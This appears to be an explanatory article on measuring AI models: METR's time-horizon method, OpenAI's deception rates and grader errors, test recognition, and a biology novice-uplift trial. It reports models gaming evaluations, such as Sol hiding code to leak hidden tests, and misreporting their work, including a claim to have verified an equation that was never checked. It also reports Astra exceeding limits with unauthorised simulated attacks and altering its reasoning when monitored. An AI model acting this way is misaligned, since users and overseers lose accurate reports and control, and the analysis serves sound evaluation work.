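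The relative difficulty matters because most researchers can run only the public games. *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to model each game, used all 25 public games. Its results can't confirm or contradict Astra's scores on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize has to keep closed so that developers don't train on it.

Developers also need to explain changes to scores they have already given out. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's draft announcement for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the live version gave 99.99%. The two figures may come from different reasoning-effort settings, since ARC Prize's table lists Astra at 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI has proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. In this case, naming the reasoning effort beside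 each score would probably have been enough.

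## METR's time horizon: measuring ability by length of task

The evaluator METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, whereas ARC-AGI-3 compares a model's number of moves with people's. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

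A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. A model that completes a two-hour task is usually several times faster than a person.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

For most of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program scores each one.

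METR first hires people to do the tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very long times less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. If METR has no time from a successful attempt at a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

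The model then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and either passes or fails each time. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and b that best fit the results. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the success rate is 50%.

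For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Each time the task length doubles, its odds of success are multiplied by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, so it would succeed on about 35% of tasks that take people 640 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. To reach those odds, the task length has to halve ln(4)/0.6, or about 2.31, times:

80% horizon = 320 / 2^2.31 ≈ 64.5 minutes

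METR writes its formula with natural logarithms, so the same slope becomes 0.87. Real curves can be much flatter than this one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, almost eleven times as long as its 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

A 50% success rate can also mean that a model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

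### How revisions change the trend

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also switched to UK AISI's testing software, but this affected the results less than the change in tasks did. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
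| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the model's attempts. They are so wide that one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR that month, had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more precise.

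METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against models' release dates. The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising those for recent models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. At 109 days, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, and at 89 days about seventeenfold, so changing the tasks alone had a large effect on any forecast. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to keep its old estimates for the earliest models.

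In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its method had penalized steep slopes, which made the curves too flat. Strong models pass most of the tasks, so a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50% at too long a task and overstates their time horizons. METR's note on the correction says it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The values in the table predate the correction.

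Such a cut changes the doubling time more when the period measured is shorter. GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 came out about 32 months apart, and their horizons on the new suite imply a doubling every 4.9 months. If Opus 4.5's horizon were cut by the full 20% and GPT-4's stayed the same, the doubling time would be 5.2 months. o3 and Opus 4.5 came out about seven months apart, and the same cut to Opus 4.5 would lengthen the doubling time between them from 5.0 months to 6.5. The long-run trend is therefore much more reliable than any claim about how fast models have improved in the past few months.

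The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always mean the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models with a method that allows a curved relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons rose through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates how much models improved in those years compared with later ones.

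### Where the tasks run out

METR uses time horizons in its safety judgements. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR considered this an expected improvement on GPT-5, with low risk from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and operate outside human control. A wide range is good enough for such a judgement if even its upper end is well below the level that would cause concern.

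By early 2026, the best models were too strong for the suite to provide that kind of reassurance. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the long ones, METR has little data on where its success rate falls to half, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst draws the curve. In its March note, METR tried several other ways of drawing the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time.

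| Analysis | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, giving the model credit for every short task lowers its horizon. A standard logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter length.

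The fall on private tasks could indicate contamination, but METR found little evidence of it. Opus 4.6 had done especially well on a handful of public tasks about optimising machine-learning systems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Even without contamination, a few tasks can have a large effect on the result. All the alternative estimates are within the original 95% interval, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours.

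METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so the chart could no longer show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models, or whether progress had sped up.

### How to score a model that cheats

In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

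METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats. This rule gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours), about the same as Opus 4.6. The rule makes sense because the model hasn't done the work, and a customer who asks for a working program has no use for one that passes the tests but doesn't work. But the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so the rule can underestimate its ability.

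If METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours. One reason to discard them is that they don't show whether the model could have solved the task without cheating. But discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. It can also bias the estimate upward if a model cheats mostly when it's stuck, because it removes many of the tasks the model can't do.

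When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate passed 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts at nearly seven full-time working weeks. Finding a hidden flaw in a test can take skill, and a capability evaluation should arguably count it. Counting cheating as success also makes sense if the instructions didn't clearly forbid the method. But using a shortcut that an expert could find in ten minutes doesn't show that a model can do a 20-hour task.

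METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Two are far beyond the 16 hours the suite can measure. The lowest depends on METR catching every cheat, because an undetected cheat counts as an honest success. METR searches the attempts with language models and keywords, and several people check any that look suspicious. It also thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different result with the same model.

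METR still had to decide how dangerous Sol was. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurement.

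### How well the measure stands up to criticism

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic. A program marks them, they involve no cooperation or competition with others, and a mistake has serious consequences in only a few. METR had acknowledged these differences from real work in its original paper. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the whole result is judged rather than only what a program can check.

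METR defends the measure by arguing that models improve at similar rates in different kinds of work, even though their time horizons differ widely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, though the data for many of them were less reliable. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Most of these fields showed a similar exponential trend.

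In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes that the trend carries over to real work. He argues that at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The 50% horizon can be roughly estimated from the success rates OpenAI published for its research agents on tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October rates reaches 50% at a little over two hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. These estimates support Naam's view that benchmarks greatly overstate the horizon for real research. They give weaker support to his claim about growth, since a five-month doubling time is only somewhat longer than that of METR's recent trend.

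Another common objection is that a 50% success rate is too low. The METR author agrees that some work is worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. But measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and nearly all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. In SWE-bench Verified, far more than 2% of the tasks were faulty, even after developers had screened them by hand. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which show a similar trend, but they come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizons and so aren't an independent check.

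The human times are probably the weakest part of the data. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In its March note, METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Witkin also criticises METR for timing a very small, biased sample of its staff's peers.

Errors in the human task times can make horizons too long or too short. The people METR hires don't know the project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day, which lengthens the horizon. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if only the fastest people finish a task, it will look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that including failed attempts raised horizons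 by 28–47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

That would be expected if the errors affect all tasks about equally. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the trend would stay the same. The trend changes only if the error grows with task length, for example if METR overestimates the times for long tasks more than for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a similar concern, that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

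### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

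According to this update, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays these figures from The Information. That doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for models released since 2024 and almost the same as the 109 days on its original suite. The update covers different tasks and newer models, so the longer doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that progress has slowed.

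The update also included tasks with no simple right answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers have improved their models' coding and mathematics partly by training them on problems whose answers a program can check, a method that is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

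## How often models deceive users: OpenAI's failure rates

METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. Developers also measure misconduct itself, including deception, and OpenAI has tracked how often its models deceive users, starting with GPT-5. In December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time in real use and 88.8% of the time in one constructed test. Both figures can be accurate because they cover different cases.

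### How OpenAI counts deception

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Examples include lying about what a tool returned, inventing facts or citations, sounding more certain in the answer than in the reasoning, and claiming to be working in the background when nothing is happening. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead.

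To measure a failure rate, evaluators choose a set of cases, have the model respond to each, and run a grader that flags failures. People then check some of the grader's decisions.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 for deception in three kinds of cases. First, to cover real use, it took large samples of conversations from a pre-release trial and had monitors read the model's chain of thought. Second, to cover hard cases, it used prompts like those that had previously led to deception in ChatGPT. Third, it gave the model tasks it could not do. It removed the images from a set of questions about charts, made every web-browsing call return an error, and set impossible coding tasks.

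| Cases | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Hard cases based on past deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

In real conversations, GPT-5.2 deceived users much less often than GPT-5.1 and slightly less often than GPT-5. It did worse in three of the four constructed tests. OpenAI found that some of the prompts with missing images had strict instructions, such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 tended to obey them and make up an answer instead of pointing out that there was no image. Strict instructions explain only part of the increase, since the rate also rose with lenient ones.

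Some of the coding tasks didn't match the codebase the model was working in. In these cases, GPT-5.2 often tried to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. If so, the 25.6% figure probably includes some behaviour that doesn't fit OpenAI's definition of deception.

### Which figures can be compared

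The table's two columns can be compared because they come from the same card. OpenAI has changed its methods and its list of deceptive behaviours between cards.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI started to replay old conversations, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, replaced the last answer with a new one from GPT-5.4, and labelled the new answers automatically. It also added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 to the ones it checked for: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI used the results mainly to look for large increases in bad behaviour.

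OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a revised version of this method, called deployment simulation. OpenAI drew a random sample of text-only ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow it to use their data. It then had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each write new final answers and compared them. Sol concealed its uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often.

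OpenAI used a statistical test to decide which changes were unlikely to be noise. It accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm for each behaviour and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once. If ten behaviours hadn't changed, it could expect about one false alarm.

Comparing the cards' harassment figures can also be misleading. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's answers would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 answers. Its estimate for Sol was more than 80% lower, at 8.6 per 100,000, but by then OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release.

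Failure rates can also depend on the model's reasoning setting. In an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for most use. But it suspects that Sol misbehaves in coding partly because it is more persistent at the highest settings. The measured rates could therefore be too low for people who use the model as a coding agent.

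The next table lists some of the changes OpenAI has reported. The GPT-5.5 results come from *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz's review of that model's card.

| New model | Cases | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Deception fell from 7.7% to 1.6% | GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Replayed conversations | Less inventing of tool results and passing off partial answers as complete; more overconfidence and pretending to be human | GPT-5.4 |
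| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed conversations | About 30% less misrepresentation of completed work | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | More than 54,000 internal coding tasks | About half as many flags for serious misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Alignment tests | More likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports | GPT-6 Astra |

These changes can't be multiplied together to get a long-term trend. For example, the flags for GPT-6 Astra cover more than deception and come from work by OpenAI employees, which is very different from ordinary ChatGPT use.

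OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

It is harder to judge how much worse GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report by The New Stack that the model is "twice as likely to hide coding failures", but notes that the headline doesn't specify what the model is compared with. A doubling could be a rise from 0.5% to 1% or from 30% to 60%, and a customer would care much more about the second.

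### Failures too rare to see in a test

Even a model that never fails in a test may fail often in absolute terms once many people use it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

If evaluators find no failures in 10,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. To rule out rates above one in a million, evaluators would need about three million cases without a failure. If a behaviour never appeared in a simulation as large as the one for GPT-6 Astra, which had 54,000 tasks, they could only rule out rates above about 1 in 18,000.

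This assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use and that the grader misses nothing. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, the limit for 10,000 clean cases rises to about 3.3 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small sample by estimating the probability that each prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than just recording whether each answer fails. They can do this by running the same prompt many times. For a specific output, they can also calculate the probability from those the model assigns to each successive piece of text.

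Most prompts carry almost no risk, so what matters at scale is how bad the worst ones are. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably as the sample gets larger. The relation is roughly

−ln(p_max) = c × n^(−k)

Here p_max is the probability for the riskiest of n prompts, and the researchers fit the constants c and k to the riskiest prompts in their test.

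For example, the riskiest of 100 prompts might have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 might have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The left side of the formula falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of a million prompts will have about a 6.5% chance. An evaluator who asked each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

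Forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. But the method relies on future prompts being similar to the test prompts. If users find a new kind of jailbreak or start using the model for a new kind of work, the forecast could be far too low.

### When the grader makes mistakes

People can't read tens of thousands of conversations for every release, so developers rely on models to grade most of them. Even an accurate grader can give a very misleading rate when failures are rare. Suppose that a model deceives users in 0.1% of answers, and that the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of good answers. Out of 100,000 answers, the results would be:

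| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All answers | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The grader reports a rate of about 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate, and about 92% of its flags are false. An evaluator who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

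Here s is the share of failures the grader catches, and f is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%.

A small error in f changes the corrected rate a lot. If the evaluator estimated f at 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give a true rate of 0.21%, more than twice the right answer. At 1.1%, it would give a negative rate. To measure f to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 good answers.

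Checking only the flagged answers takes much less work. In the example, reviewers could read all 1,089 and find the 90 real failures, but they would still miss the other ten among the nearly 99,000 unflagged answers. To estimate how many failures a grader misses, evaluators can test it on known failures, though these may be easier to spot than undiscovered ones.

OpenAI ran a similar test for GPT-5.5, covering serious misbehaviour in general, not just deception. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's classifier caught 20 of 21 severe cases but only 69% of a wider set of 63 borderline ones. With only 21 severe cases tested, the true share of severe cases it catches could plausibly be as low as 76%. Mowshowitz concludes that the classifier works when the model does something flagrantly bad in a way OpenAI expected, and may not work otherwise.

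Hand checks can also show that a test is faulty. When OpenAI reviewed some surprising results for GPT-5.4, it found that its monitor checked for anything suspicious, while the grader checked for one particular failure. The two often disagreed even when neither was obviously wrong. OpenAI decided to drop two tests until it could fix them.

### How a grading error can look like a change in the model

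The increases in overconfidence and pretending to be human that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 may have come from grading errors. OpenAI suspected differential false positives, where the grader wrongly flagged good answers more often for GPT-5.5 than for the model it was compared with. This could happen if GPT-5.5 writes in a style that the grader misclassifies as overconfidence.

The table shows what could happen with a grader that catches 90% of failures.

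| Situation | True rate | Good answers wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.1% | 1% | 1.09% |
| New model that is equally honest but confuses the grader more | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.59% |
| New model that deceives twice as often | 0.2% | 1% | 1.18% |
| Old model with a more precise grader | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.59% |

The new model that is as honest as the old one appears 46% worse, while the one that deceives twice as often appears only 8% worse. Switching to a more precise grader nearly halves the old model's measured deception rate, even though the model hasn't changed.

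A developer that changes its grader can solve part of the problem by grading both models' answers with the new one. That doesn't help if the grader reacts differently to each model's style. In that case, people have to check a random sample of flagged answers from each model, ideally without knowing which model wrote each answer.

OpenAI planned to investigate the GPT-5.5 results. Mowshowitz argues that a developer that hasn't had time to look into flaws in its test has to assume the worst until it does. Otherwise, a developer could explain away any bad result. That rule makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't make the higher rate a better estimate of how the model behaves.

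A grader can also miss more failures with one model than with another. OpenAI found this when it tested monitors that read only a model's reasoning. In tasks with unreliable tools or no possible solution, GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as if it had done the work. Sol's reasoning was more likely to treat the problem as temporary or include a plan to be open about it, but its final answer might still present unverified work as finished, which these monitors would miss.

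OpenAI uses the chain of thought to judge misalignment in its deployment simulations. If the judge gave too little weight to the final answers, some of Sol's 30% improvement in reporting its work could be due to failures the judge missed.

The risk is greater with GPT-6 Astra because it has much more control over its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of a similar length, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A low deception rate from a grader that reads Astra's reasoning is therefore less reassuring, although these results don't show that Astra hides deception from OpenAI's graders.

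### What a constructed scenario can predict

Evaluators construct scenarios because the most worrying situations may rarely occur in a sample of ordinary use. In September 2026, UK AISI published a test that gave models cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack targets without permission. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 had fewer runs.

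Financial Express reports that in some runs Astra created fake identities, dealt with simulated developers and tried to get malicious code into open-source projects. Its reasoning often showed that it had recognised the task's limits before exceeding them. The rate fell substantially when the researchers told it that anything not specifically listed was out of bounds.

The test is good evidence that Astra will sometimes go well beyond its instructions when an attack offers a way to complete the task. It also suggests a practical precaution, which is to spell out the limits. But it can't tell anyone how often Astra will do this in real use, because that also depends on how often similar situations arise:

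rate in real use = sum of (how common each situation is × failure rate in that situation)

If one in 100,000 agent tasks were like UK AISI's scenario, a 29.2% failure rate would add about three attacks per million tasks, or about 292 if one in 1,000 were like it. The Next Web reported that the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so the rate for customers could be lower still.

GPT-5.5's true rate could also be higher than the measured 0%. If the institute had run the test 20 times, for example, a true rate of up to 14% would still be plausible, and GPT-5.5 might be no safer than Sol.

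A different scenario can reverse the order of the models. In OpenAI's test based on a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI cited this test to support its claim that Astra was its most aligned model. The two tests suggest that neither model is reliably better at staying within limits, and that the result depends heavily on the task and the wording of the instructions.

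A test scenario is most useful for finding out why a model fails. The missing-image test showed OpenAI that GPT-5.2 puts strict formatting instructions ahead of admitting that it can't see an image. A developer can train a model to handle that conflict better without knowing how often users cause it.

### When the model recognises a test

All these rates could be wrong if models behave differently when they recognise a test. For example, a model might deceive users 2% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, its measured rate will be 0.4%. If the next model behaves the same way but recognises 95% of the test cases, its measured rate will be 0.1%. The new model will appear to deceive users a quarter as often, although it has only become better at recognising tests.

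A test can also overstate a model's failure rate, because a model that realises a network is simulated may consider it harmless to attack. This could have affected UK AISI's results. Even so, a model that attacks any network it believes is simulated could cause serious damage if it mistook a real network for a simulation.

There is good evidence that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz describes the earlier model as already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it. He thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always be aware of them unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the evidence, but it is a reasonable assumption for anyone deciding how much to trust a low failure rate. OpenAI also accepts that evaluation awareness limits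 what its alignment tests can show.

Evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is harder to get, because evaluators have to compare the model's conduct with and without that awareness. OpenAI did something similar by telling Astra that its chain of thought was being monitored. In some cases, Financial Express reports, Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful simulated attacks it wrote none. OpenAI also found cases where Astra reasoned about how it was being evaluated or monitored and acted in a way that could undermine the assessment. Being told about monitoring is different from working out that it is in a test, but the results show that Astra can adjust what evaluators see.

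Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, because the user's messages contain none of the odd details that can give away an invented scenario. It also gives evaluators realistic proportions of easy and hard requests, which constructed tests can't do.

The method still has gaps. OpenAI replaces only the last answer, so it can't tell how the conversation would have gone if the new model had written the earlier answers too. People may also use a more capable model for different things, and a model might detect that the earlier answers differ in style from its own.

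Coding agents are harder to replay because they change files and use other software. For Sol, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool use. It then showed Sol pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. Sol wrongly chose the simulated session 42% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the simulations were fairly convincing, but Sol could sometimes tell the difference.

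OpenAI also checks its simulations by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 100 times in 100,000 real answers might show up 67 or 150 times in the simulation. That gap is larger than most of the changes OpenAI reported for Sol. Because OpenAI simulated both models, errors that affect them equally should cancel out, but the check can't show whether they do.

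The best way to check a forecast is to compare it with what happens when people use the model. For coding, the simulation predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, Sol would more often do things users would strongly object to. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. In one case, Sol edited a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

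## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

OpenAI could check its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol against its employees' use of the model, but nobody can safely check a forecast about biological weapons that way. Developers therefore rely on substitutes such as written questions for biologists. In 2025 Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial to test whether models that do well on such questions also help beginners succeed in a laboratory.

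### What written tests showed

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virus research. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use that ability. They gave tasks from eight benchmarks to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without models on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

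The researchers came mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio. Only ten people answered the written questions, and another 47 did the coding tasks, so much of the evidence depends on a few people. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage if the novices took longer. Even so, the study is good evidence that models from mid-2025 helped novices a lot with computer-based biology tasks.

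### The trial and its result

Active Site's trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), used models of the same generation. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using a model. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests.

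Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used non-hazardous materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody could combine them to make anything dangerous. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each sample.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). A gap of one person is far too small to show that either group did better.

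The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was a little wider and statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for the fact that testing several tasks makes a false positive more likely.

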